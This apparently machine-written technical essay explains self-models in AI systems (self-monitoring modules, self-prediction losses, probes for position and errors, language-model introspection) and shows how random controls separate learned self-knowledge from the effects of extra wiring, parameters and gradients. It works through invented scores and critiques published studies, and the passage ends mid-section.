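# Trained self-models in AI systems and the random controls that test what training adds

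## Self-models and the question of what training adds

A self-model is a part or state of a system that carries information about the system itself and that the system can use. The information may concern the system's body, internal activity, likely mistakes or habits. The idea comes from psychology, and an early, well-studied example is the body schema, the brain's model of its own body. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since built self-models into artificial systems, and others have looked for them in systems not designed to have them.

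Systems with a self-model sometimes outperform systems without one. Self-knowledge could explain the improvement, but adding a self-model to a neural network also adds connections, adjustable numbers and a new training target, any of which could have the same effect. Random controls are comparison systems that help distinguish these explanations. They keep some of what the self-model added but replace the learned part with random numbers or random training targets.

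### Networks and training in plain words

A neural network takes in numbers that represent pixels, sensor readings or words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The intermediate results are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. In a recurrent network, some activations carry over from one moment to the next, which gives the network a memory.

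Before training, a program sets the weights to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. The program's random-number generator starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same numbers. Experimenters repeat a run with many seeds because a good result from one seed could be due to chance.

Training then adjusts the weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. The training program changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this many thousands of times. An auxiliary loss is a second loss, for a side task, added to the main one. Since the two tasks usually share layers, training on the side task also changes weights that the main task depends on.

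Here, "architecture" means everything fixed before training: the connections, the layer sizes, the number of weights (also called parameters) and how the program draws their initial values.

### Four things called a self-model

The most literal kind of self-model is a separate module that monitors the rest of the agent. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents for a small grid world in which they had to tell two faint cues apart and then bet on having been right. One module in these agents receives a summary of the agent's working memory, the agent's recurrent state, and the scores the agent is about to use to pick an action, but no direct input from the world. It computes a compact code from these inputs, and this code is the only input to the part of the agent that outputs confidence. An experimenter can locate this self-model in the architecture and switch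 it off.

Other researchers use the word for a training objective. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, took ordinary image and text classifiers and widened the last layer, so that a network had to output its classification and also a prediction of its own activations in an earlier layer. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2$$

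where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ holds the $n$ true activations, $\hat{a}$ holds the predicted ones, and the coefficients $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each task counts. Both $a$ and $\hat{a}$ depend on the network's weights. Training can therefore shrink the second term by predicting better or by making the activations easier to predict, and Premakumar and colleagues found that the networks did become simpler. No later computation takes the predictions as input, and the researchers cut those outputs off before measuring how complex the network was. "Self-model" here names a pressure during training more than a working component.

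A self-model can also form without being a training target. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in unfamiliar houses. The robots had no vision or touch, only a running record of their own movement, and were rewarded for progress towards the goal. Training included no collision labels. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes another network's activations as input, and it detected almost without error whether the robot's last action had ended in a collision. The network had evidently learned to register when a forward step produced an abnormal movement. Similarly, in *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a probe on a language model's activations, taken after it had processed a question but before it produced a word,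 to predict whether its answer would be correct.

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, stretch this usage further. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, wiggle and bob in rotation, and found a group of neurons that changed less than the rest at each switch. They call this group a self because, they argue, the robot is the only thing all the tasks have in common. That inference is open to doubt, since the simulated physics was also the same in every task, and stability alone cannot show that the neurons encode the body. Damaging the group did hurt performance more than damaging the neurons tied to particular tasks, which shows that the group matters.

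The last usage concerns what language models report about themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) define self-modelling purely by behaviour, so a model succeeds when its answers about itself match what it does. In one example, they added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem. This changed the usual answer of two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 623 to 622, but both models predicted that the edit would make no difference. Under this definition, a correct prediction counts whatever its source, including general knowledge of how language models behave.

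*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that says it is a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training data. The stricter definition is close to what researchers call privileged access, which means that a system can report information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs could not recover equally well.

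### Why a self-model might help, and why it might be redundant

Some of the optimism comes from theories of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. Phua draws from this the testable prediction that an agent that loses its self-monitor should still do the task but lose any sense of how well it is doing, much as patients with blindsight respond correctly to things they report not seeing. According to attention schema theory, associated with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the brain builds a simplified predictive model of its own attention, which should make attention easier to control. Graziano, who also worked on the self-prediction study by Premakumar and colleagues, links this model to understanding other people, because modelling one's own attention and modelling someone else's recruit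 overlapping brain systems.

Physical trials in robotics are slow and can cause damage, but a robot that can predict how its body will move can practise using those predictions instead. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, had simulated robots move at random, trained a network on the data to predict the body's next state, and then taught the robots to walk using the network's predictions in place of the simulator. The advantage over learning directly from the same amount of data grew with the number of independent movements the body could make. The study covered only six body types, which is weak evidence for a general law, but the trend makes sense because a more complicated body leaves more to predict.

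Self-models may be redundant. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, added three self-monitoring modules to an agent that had to find food and avoid predators, and they brought no measurable benefit. The modules computed their outputs from the agent's hidden states, which the agent had computed from its observations. Xie calls these outputs "a lossy, delayed re-encoding" of data the agent already had.

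Information theory has a precise version of this. Let $Z$ be some fact about the system, such as whether its next answer will be wrong. Let $h$ be its activations and let $m = g(h)$ be the output of a self-model that has only $h$ to work with. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(Z; m) \leq I(Z; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. However long anyone trains $g$, its output cannot carry more information about $Z$ than the activations already did.

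But this argument alone proves too much, because it applies equally to every layer of every network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) used the same inequality to show that the representations inside BERT, a widely used language model, contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. People still found BERT useful because it puts the information into a form that a simple program can work with. A self-model could be useful in the same way, by turning scattered signs of coming failure into a single number that the rest of the agent can act on. The inequality also doesn't apply to a self-model with its own source of information, such as an extra sensor on the body. So redundancy is a serious possibility in any particular system, and an experiment has to settle whether the self-model there is redundant.

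### Where a benefit can come from

If a system with a trained self-model beats the same system without one, the whole gain might come from the wiring, the extra parameters and the extra training signal. These could help even if the self-model had learned nothing about the system.

Adding a module to a network has effects whatever the weights are, because the module opens a new route for information or forces it through a narrow channel. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input in scrambled form. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing methods, that probes can decode significant information from random features. Outside language, *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI models with the brain activity of people learning video games, cites evidence that untrained networks can predict such activity almost as well as trained networks of the same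 architecture.

Extra parameters are the least interesting explanation for better performance, but often a plausible one. The three modules made Xie's agent about 40 percent larger, and an agent with that many more weights might do better wherever the designer put them.

The extra gradient from an auxiliary loss is easier to overlook. It changes the layers that the loss shares with the main task. Premakumar and colleagues, for example, found that adding such a loss made their networks simpler, but a different side task might have had the same effect. The gradient can also do harm if it makes the shared layers' states easier to predict but less useful for choosing actions.

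The remaining part is learned content, which is what the self-model's weights hold because they were trained on this particular system. Only this part should be called learned self-knowledge. In Phua's agents, it would be the knowledge of which patterns in working memory tend to come before a mistake by that agent. Replacing the trained weights with random ones removes this knowledge but leaves the wiring and the parameter count unchanged.

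### Present, used and useful

The word "contributed" is also ambiguous. A delivery robot might have a worn left wheel and a number in its memory that rises whenever the wheel slips. A probe can recover the slipping from that number, so the information is present. If an engineer holds the number at zero and the robot drives exactly as before, the robot does not use the information. In a second robot, the same number makes the motors slow down, and holding it at zero stops the slowing, so this robot does use the information. But if slipping never delayed a delivery or damaged a parcel, slowing down gains nothing, and the information isn't useful even though the robot uses it.

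Philosophers draw part of this distinction too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, including that a pattern of activations must bear information about a property and that the system must use that information to perform a task. A system may use the information for one task but not another. When Phua removed the self-model from trained agents, the agents classified the cues about as well as before, but their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

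Belinkov stresses that a probe can show only whether information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. A model can make little use of information that a probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing internal features that only the probe relied on flipped the language model's true-or-false answer on about 6 percent of statements, compared with 13 to 27 percent for features that both the probe and the model relied on.

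A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced activations at chosen points in image models that count objects and recorded whether the count changed. In the middle layers, replacing activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at these positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

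A gain in performance also does not prove that a network uses its self-model. Self-prediction simplified the classifiers of Premakumar and colleagues even though nothing downstream took the predictions as input. It did not make them more accurate at recognising handwritten digits, but if it had, the self-model would have been useful without the network using any of its output.

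## Choosing a control: what each random baseline holds fixed

To separate these explanations, experimenters compare the scores of several versions of the same system, called arms. The full arm has the trained self-model, and every other arm lacks some part of it. A difference in score between two arms can only come from something that differs between them, so the choice of control limits what experimenters can conclude.

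| Control | When the change happens | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | Before training | The main task and its data | Wiring, parameters, extra loss and learned content | The self-model as a package helps |
| Capacity-matched control | Before training | The number of parameters | The module's wiring, loss and learned content | The self-model beats a larger network |
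| Frozen random module | Before training | Wiring and number of parameters | All training of the module | Training the module adds something |
| Random-target control | Before training | Wiring, parameters and the form of the loss | The link between the targets and the system | Learning about the system itself adds something |
| Lesion | After training | All the other trained weights | The module's output | The trained system depends on that output |
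| Scrambling | After training | The other weights and an active module | The match between the output and the moment | The system uses what the output carries from moment to moment |
| Untrained copy | When probing | Architecture, inputs and probe | Everything the network learned | Training put the information there |
| Random labels | When fitting a probe or self-model | The cases and how often each label occurs | The link between a case and its label | The score reflects a real regularity |
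| Decoupled-experience control | During training | The statistics of the agent's signals | The causal link from its actions to those signals | The self-model depends on the agent's own influence |
| Another trained model | When testing reports | The inputs and the questions | Access to the first system's internal states | The system has privileged access |

### Arms that train from the beginning

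Comparing the full system with one that has no self-model module measures the module's overall effect on performance. That may be all an engineer needs to decide whether to install a self-model, because better performance is useful whatever its cause. But the comparison can't identify the cause of any improvement, because the two systems differ in wiring, size, training signal and learned content all at once.

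A capacity-matched control holds model size fixed. Xie, for example, widened an agent's layers from 32 to 40 units, giving it 38,649 parameters, compared with about 38,400 in an agent whose decisions depended on self-monitoring modules. The added parameters may not be equally useful in the two agents, because wider layers give the agent more memory throughout, while a self-model's parameters may affect only one narrow pathway. So this control tests whether a self-model is a better use of parameters than a bigger network, but not what the self-model learned.

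A frozen random module is much closer to the full arm. It sits in the same place, receives the same inputs and sends its output to the same layers, but its weights keep their initial random values. The comparison is fair only if the random output has the same dimensions and roughly the same range as the trained one. The self-prediction loss also has to be off, because its gradient would otherwise still reach the shared layers through the frozen weights. Since a single random draw may happen to suit the task, each seed should get a new one.

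Even then, the full arm has more trainable capacity if the main task's gradient normally reaches the module, because frozen weights count as parameters but cannot learn. An experimenter can check for this by adding an arm in which the module trains on the main task alone.

A random module can also fail as a control by breaking the system. In a pilot experiment, Phua replaced the self-model with a fixed random compressor, and the agents did so badly at the task even without noise that comparing their tolerance to noise meant little. Xie's study had no frozen random module at the agent's decision layer, and Xie concedes that it therefore could not separate the effects of self-monitoring from those of extra capacity.

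The random-target control lets the module train, but on values that have nothing to do with the system. The shared layers still receive an extra gradient. How closely that gradient resembles the real one depends on the targets. If $r$ is a random target drawn afresh at every step and $\hat{r}$ is the module's prediction, the expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{r} - r \rVert^2$$

is smallest when $\hat{r}$ equals the average of $r$. The module soon learns to output that average, and from then on the gradient is mostly noise. Self-prediction, by contrast, can keep pushing on the shared layers for as long as there is something left to predict. Targets from a fixed random function of the input avoid this problem, because the module can learn them. They do carry information about the input, however, so they are random only in the sense that nobody chose them to be useful. A study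 that reports a random-target control should say which kind it used.

The decoupled-experience control changes the agent's history and leaves the module unchanged. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) replaced a small agent's actions with noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation but that the agent did not cause. Unlike the module controls, this control can test claims that a system learns about itself by acting.

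### Changing a finished system

Lesions and scrambling need no second training run. The experimenter runs one trained system intact, then runs it again with the self-model's output altered. Both runs use the same weights everywhere else, so differences between seeds cannot explain the result.

Replacing a module's output with zeros removes its information, but the rest of the system may never have received zeros from it in training. Scrambling, which substitutes the module's own outputs from other moments, keeps each value realistic. It also preserves anything constant, such as a steady signal that happens to set the right level for a later layer. If the system does well with scrambled outputs and badly with zeros, it probably needs the module to be active but doesn't use the module's information about the present moment.

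A less disruptive control leaves the self-model running but doesn't use it for one decision. Tomaszewski (2026) did this in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* with a small artificial network of 24 components. The system switched its components off, one or two at a time, and trained a self-model to predict how much each removal would change the output. It then had to choose which of six candidate pairs would do the least harm if switched off. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is the worst, random picks scored 0.38 and picks guided by the self-model scored 0.26. The self-model was identical in both conditions, so the gain came from using its predictions.

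Tomaszewski also tried a cruder rule, which added up the measured effects of removing each component alone. The self-model did not significantly outperform this rule. A comparison with random choice can show that a system benefits from self-knowledge without showing that it needs a learned self-model to do so.

### Controls for claims about information

Some claims are about what a network represents, not how well it performs. The evidence that a network represents its own upcoming errors, for example, is usually a probe's accuracy, so the probe needs controls. The usual baseline is an untrained copy of the network, because networks with random weights already carry a good deal of information about their inputs.

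*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish, lists several kinds of random control. A researcher can randomise every weight, randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use an earlier, partly trained version of the model. These test different things. For instance, randomising one block shows whether training that block mattered, while a partly trained version helps show when the information appeared. The paper recommends that researchers report which control they chose. Several of these checks take little compute even for large models, since they need no retraining and at most one extra run of the network over the data.

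Random labels test the fitting procedure. The researcher shuffles the answers among the cases and fits the probe or self-model again, so a good score can only come from chance or a flaw in the procedure. Tomaszewski applied this to the self-model by shuffling the measured effects among the pairs of removed components. This kept the number of examples and the distribution of values the same, but the self-model's average error on untried pairs rose from 0.014 to 0.074. The original predictions therefore depended on the true pairing.

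To test whether the information is private to the system, the baseline has to be another model that gets the same inputs and is trained to predict the first one's behaviour. If it predicts that behaviour as well as the first system does, the first system's accurate self-reports are not evidence of privileged access. An untrained copy or random labels cannot show that the information is private.

### Why the timing of the random part matters

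An experimenter can install a random module before training or swap one in afterwards, and the results mean different things even if the two modules have identical weights.

When the module is random from the start, the rest of the system learns to work with it. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) describes an early version of this design, in which parts of a transformer kept their random initial weights throughout training. The random parts still transform the data, and "it is up to the remaining components to accommodate them." *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze the random weights that set how strongly each word in a text influences the others, and its language models performed competitively with fully trained ones. A more drastic version, which mixed words using the same random weights for every text, stayed competitive on many tasks but did worse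 on language modelling and on tasks that require finding and continuing an earlier pattern.

Adaptation has limits, and a frozen random part can perform clearly worse than a trained one. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a trained language model, with a frozen random transformer of the same width, number of attention heads and scaling. On a task built on a simple cellular automaton, where lower scores are better, the random transformer scored 0.474 and 0.493 with two different seeds, and the trained layers scored 0.252. The random version's training loss stayed at the level of random guessing for all 50,000 steps. Neither system was a self-model, but the result shows that the control can detect learned content when that content matters.

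When a module is replaced after training, the later layers have no chance to adapt, because they learned to use the original module's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that result. Deletion is the loss of the information the original output carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement output, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

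Spoofing can do more damage than deletion. Li and Janson searched for the constant value that did the least damage when it replaced a component of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. Like zeros, a constant deletes all the component's information about the current sentence. But for the median component, the best constant did only 11 percent as much damage as zeros and 18 percent as much as an output taken from another sentence. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value.

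*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that replacement with zeros or noise can take a model well outside its usual range of activations, while averages and outputs from other inputs keep it closer to that range. But these last two replacements remove only the information that varies between inputs.

An attention experiment shows how much the timing can change a score. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to follow a falling ball through visual noise, using a movable window that cleared the noise inside it. The agent could also freely move a square on a separate display, and it learned to do so in a way that hinted at where its window was. The highest possible tracking reward was 4.

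| Arm | Mean tracking reward |
|---|---|
| Trained with the square, intact | 3.74 |
| Trained with the square, square removed afterwards | −0.82 |
| Trained with the square, square moved at random afterwards | 0.93 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 |

The agent that lost the square after training did worse than one that had never had it. Part of that drop seems to come from the sudden change, although each condition had only one agent and the agent trained without the square had not finished learning by the researchers' own criterion. Piefke and colleagues prefer the random moves as a control, because the agent had never trained without the square. But the random moves still left some information about the window's position. The square moved down one row at each step, as the window did, and a classifier could use it to locate the window 40 percent of the time, against 1.6 percent by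 chance. That may be one reason the score with random moves stayed so far above the others.

Retraining after a removal undoes much of the disruption. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recommends retraining in studies that delete parts of the input, because otherwise a drop in performance could reflect either lost information or unfamiliar data. The same applies to removing parts of a network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing a quarter of the filters from a layer of an image classifier reduced accuracy by varying amounts, and one more pass through the training data brought it back to within a percentage point of the original.

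But retraining also changes what the experiment measures. A score taken straight after a lesion gives some evidence of what the trained system was relying on, while a score taken after retraining shows whether the system could manage without it. A frozen random module present from the start has the same limitation as retraining, because the rest of the system may learn whatever the self-model would have supplied. The trained and random arms then tie even though the full system has real self-knowledge and uses it. The tie shows that learned content brought no advantage, and only a lesion or scrambling could show whether the full system was using it.

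### Splitting a gain into its parts

With $P$ for the score of each arm, the headline gain splits as follows:

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{none}} = (P_{\text{frozen}} - P_{\text{none}}) + (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{frozen}})$$

The equation holds because the score with the frozen random module cancels out. The first bracket is the gain from wiring and capacity. The second is the gain from training the module. This gain combines the effect of learned content with any side effect of the extra gradient on the shared layers.

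Suppose that an agent scores 70 without a module, 76 with a frozen random module, 77 with a random-target control and 78 with its trained self-model. These numbers are invented. A report that compared only the first and last arms would announce a gain of 8 points from self-modelling. The frozen random module already accounts for 6 of them, which leaves 2 for training the module. The random-target control then splits those 2 points again:

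$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{frozen}} = (P_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{frozen}}) + (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{target}}) = 1 + 1$$

One point comes from having any extra training signal, and one from having the system's own states as the target. (Differences this small would mean something only with enough repeated runs.)

That last split depends on the order in which the experimenter adds the extra gradient and self-knowledge. In the calculation above, the extra gradient came first. The experimenter could instead train the module on the system's own states while blocking its gradient from reaching the shared layers, so that the module learns about the system without affecting those layers. Suppose this arm scores 78, again an invented number.

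| | No extra gradient in shared layers | Extra gradient in shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| Module learns nothing about the system | 76 (frozen random module) | 77 (random-target control) |
| Module learns about the system | 78 (gradient blocked) | 78 (full) |

Starting from 76, self-knowledge now adds 2 points and the extra gradient adds nothing after it. In the earlier order, each added 1. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the two ingredients overlap: either can supply the same point of improvement, and whichever comes first gets the credit for it. The size of the overlap is the score with both ingredients, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither:

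$$78 - 77 - 78 + 76 = -1$$

If the result were zero, the order would not matter. A positive result would mean that the ingredients' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In this example, learned self-knowledge accounts for 1 or 2 of the headline 8 points.

Tomaszewski used similar arithmetic on the parts of a network, comparing the damage from removing two components together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For most pairs the sum was very accurate, with an average error of 0.004. For a set of pairs that included known interactions, the average error was 0.054. Splitting a gain into parts carries a similar risk of missing interactions, and the only direct way to check for them is to run all four combinations.

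The capacity-matched control is not part of this chain, because it gives the self-model's parameters to the rest of the network. If a larger network without a self-model scored 79 in the invented example, the self-model would be a poor use of those parameters, even though what it learned helped performance.

### From a claim to the arms it needs

The least set of arms depends on the exact wording of the claim.

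1. *Adding the self-model improves performance.* Compare the full system with one that has no module. If the claim is that the self-model beats simply building a larger network, add a capacity-matched control.
2. *The improvement comes from what the module learned.* Add a frozen random module, present from the start of training. If the self-model's loss also changes layers that the main task uses, add a random-target control.
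3. *The improvement comes from learning about the system itself, and another side task would not have done as well.* Keep the arms from step 2 and add one in which the module learns something else that is predictable and useful. Xie acknowledges that random targets leave this possibility open, since predicting the reward or the next action might have helped as much.
4. *The trained system uses its self-model.* Take the finished system and scramble the module's output with its own outputs from other moments. A lesion is a useful second check but a weak test alone. If neither has any effect, another route may be carrying the same information.
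5. *The network contains information about itself.* Compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an untrained copy, and repeat the fit with random labels. This supports no claim about use.
6. *The self-model depends on the agent causing what it senses.* Use a decoupled-experience control.
7. *The system knows something about itself that others cannot find out as well.* Train another model on the same inputs to predict the system's behaviour.

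Many claims combine several of these. To show that an agent performs better because it uses what it has learned about itself, researchers need both the arms from steps 1 to 3 and the scrambling from step 4. The arms show where the gain comes from, and the scrambling shows whether the agent uses the self-model on the task where the gain appears.

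## Reading self-information from an untrained copy of the network

A probe for self-information might predict where an agent is, what it will do next or whether its next answer will be wrong. Experimenters fit one probe to the trained network and another to an untrained copy, and only the difference between their scores is evidence of learning.

### Running the comparison

The experimenter first runs the trained agent and records what it observes at each step, along with the fact the probe will have to predict. The untrained copy then processes the same observations in the same order. A recurrent copy has to start from the beginning of each episode (one complete run of the task), because its activations depend on everything that came before. The experimenter then fits one probe to each network and tests both on episodes kept out of the fitting. Holding out single steps isn't enough, since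 neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a probe can score well by matching one to the other. With $A$ for accuracy on the held-out episodes, the contribution of training is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{untrained}}$$

Repeating the untrained half with several sets of random weights shows how much the second term varies.

Replaying recorded observations matters because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would move more or less at random and end up in different places, so the two probes would be tested on different tasks. Comparisons between stages of training have the same problem. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear probes could read a foraging agent's position from its recurrent state, including its position 50 to 100 steps earlier or later, and their accuracy improved as training went on. That suggests training contributed, since an early version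 of an agent is close to an untrained copy. But an agent that moves more regularly is also easier to predict, which could raise accuracy even if its memory had not changed. Running every version on the same recorded journeys separates the two explanations.

Some facts about an agent, such as its next action or its errors, change with its weights. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Because the plans depend on the agent's behaviour, the study used separate data for each stage of training. That is the right way to trace how each version represents its own plans. But to find out what training added to the finished agent, the probes on the trained and untrained networks should both predict the finished agent's actions. An untrained network may choose the same action almost every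 time, and a probe for its own next action would then be right almost every time.

When the target is the finished agent's behaviour, the untrained network's score measures how well the observations predict that behaviour after passing through random layers. If the target is the agent's errors, this baseline will mostly reflect which inputs are hard. The trained network has to score higher than the baseline to support a claim that it represents its own mistakes and not just the difficulty of the input.

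The comparison also works only if the fact is hard enough to read from the network. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) used identical images to compare two saved versions of LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. A linear probe for the agent's position explained 99.77 percent of the variance in one version and 99.71 percent in the other, and a nonlinear probe scored 99.94 percent in both. Both versions were trained, but an untrained copy could also score close to 100 percent, and the near-zero difference would then reveal little about what training did.

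### Why random weights keep so much information

Chance, the score of a guess made without looking at the input, is too low a baseline for a probe, because even random layers pass on some of the input. Simple algebra shows how much of it they pass on.

Take one layer without its nonlinear function, so that $h = Wx$, where $x$ holds $d$ inputs, $h$ holds $k$ outputs and $W$ is a matrix of independent random weights from a normal distribution. Suppose first that $k = d$. A square matrix has no inverse only if its determinant is exactly zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and continuous random weights have zero probability of landing exactly on one of its zeros. So $W$ almost surely has an inverse. If a linear probe with weights $u$ could read the fact from the input as $u^\top x$, then

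$$u^\top x = u^\top W^{-1} h$$

and a probe with weights $(W^{-1})^\top u$ gives exactly the same answer from the random layer. A linear probe loses nothing in principle. In practice the layer may nearly flatten some directions, and a probe then needs more data and precision to recover them.

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs does lose something. Suppose the data are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction with no correlations, and let $u$ have length 1. A linear probe on $h$ can use only the part of $u$ that lies in the $k$-dimensional space spanned by the rows of $W$. If $P$ is the projection onto that space, the share of the fact's variance that the probe can explain is

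$$R^2 = \lVert Pu \rVert^2$$

The random weights favour no direction, so the average share is the same for all $d$ perpendicular directions. For any one draw of $W$ these $d$ shares add up to the trace of $P$, which is $k$. The average is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{k}{d}$$

A random layer that compresses 96 numbers into 16 keeps one sixth of a direction's variance on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 between draws. One sixth of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 with the true value, which is easily above chance in any large dataset.

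Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. Suppose the 96 inputs vary along only two directions. Then $x = Bs$, where $s$ holds two numbers, and $h = WBs$. The matrix $WB$ has 16 rows and two columns, so the probe has 16 equations for two unknowns. For a generic random $W$, the two columns are independent, so the probe recovers both numbers exactly.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Let $x = su + \sigma\varepsilon$, where the fact $s$ has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is isotropic noise. The best linear probe on the input explains $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in $s$. After the random layer, with $q = \lVert Pu \rVert^2$, it explains

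$$R^2 = \frac{q}{q + \sigma^2}$$

Setting $q$ to one sixth gives the following values.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Explained from the input | Explained after the random layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

So a random layer does little damage to a fact that is clear in the input, but a lot to one that noise mostly hides.

Nonlinear functions destroy some information, but they also give a linear probe new combinations of the inputs. A linear probe on an untrained copy can therefore score higher than one on the raw input, which makes the untrained copy the stricter baseline.

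A recurrent network with random weights should be poor at retaining old observations. In a simple recurrent network, $h_t = Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t$, so the contribution of an observation from $j$ steps ago is multiplied by $W^j$. If $W$ shrinks its input, old observations fade. This matters for an agent that senses only its own movements, because it must add them all up to track its position, and early moves count as much as recent ones. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, multiplies its memory at each step by a number called the forget gate. With small random weights and no added bias, the gate starts near 0.5, so only about 0.1 percent of an old entry remains after ten steps.

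*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) fits this expectation. It tested whether a probe could recover the layout of a maze's walls from the memory of a network that had moved through it. Always giving the same answer was right 80.8 percent of the time, and a four-layer probe on an untrained network did only slightly better. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so chance would have been too low a baseline even without the untrained network. The layout is a fact about the maze, but working out an agent's position can depend on the same kind of long-term memory.

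In a large 2018 reinforcement-learning study of curiosity, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave agents no game score and rewarded them for their own errors in predicting features of the next image. Features from a frozen random network worked well in many games, though learned features carried over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The policy was still trained, so the study did not show that an untrained agent can play. Later results, including the maze study, have shown more of the limits of random features. In *Borrowed Geometry*, for example, a frozen random transformer never did better than guessing on its training task.

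### An agent probed for its own position

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, looked for self-models in agents that play NetHack, a dungeon game. They started from neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that a basic form of consciousness depends on a model of oneself and a model of the world. The agents learned to find a staircase in a room of 15 by 15 squares, which in some versions contained monsters or invisible traps that teleported the agent. For each agent, the researchers recorded 230,000 pairs of activations and positions and used 200,000 to train probes to predict the agent's row and column.

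| What the agent received | Memory | Chance | Probe accuracy across maps and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole map and a 9×9 window around the agent | None | 6.7% | 8.0–35.1% |
| A 5×5 window | LSTM | 9.1% | 25.1–67.4% |
| A 3×3 window | LSTM | 7.7% | 27.6–59.7% |

Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the agents formed rudimentary models of the world and of themselves. But they report no results from an untrained agent, and the only baseline in their tables is a uniform guess among the possible rows or columns. The results show that the trained networks carried information about position, but not whether training put it there, and the answer may differ between the experiments.

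For the agents that saw the whole map, the input already contained the agent's position, because the map marks it with a symbol. Random layers would probably have passed it on. On the map with both traps and monsters, probe accuracy was highest in the convolutional layers near the input, at 33 to 35 percent, and lowest in the last layer, at 25 percent, as expected if the network passes the position along and gradually loses it. On the map with traps only, accuracy never exceeded 8.8 percent even though the position was in the input, so the probes themselves must have missed a lot. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment cannot separate an internal model from direct observation, so they then removed the map.

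The agents with memory provide better evidence. They saw only a small window, and the researchers excluded squares near the edges, where a visible wall would reveal the position. The information had to come from earlier steps, and an untrained LSTM should lose most of that quickly. But it could still retain information from a few steps back, and an agent that saw a wall two moves ago must still be near it. Agents also spend more time in some places than others, so a probe that always named the most common row would beat the uniform guess.

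Uneven movement might also explain a reversal in the results. With the 5×5 window, the best probe was right 67 percent of the time on the map with monsters and 37 percent on the plain map. With the 3×3 window, the figures were 55 percent with monsters and 60 percent on the plain map. The study's small error margins don't reflect variation between agents, because they come from training the probes ten times and not from training new agents.

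I guess that an untrained LSTM would score well below 67 percent, but the published tables don't include this baseline. Adding it would take little work, since it needs only an untrained copy, the recorded windows and the same probes. Even a large difference between the trained and untrained networks would leave open whether position belongs to a self-model or a world model, as Immertreu and colleagues point out.

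### Trained and random language models

The most detailed comparisons between trained and random networks come from language models. These comparisons concern facts about text rather than about the model, but the problem for the probe is the same.

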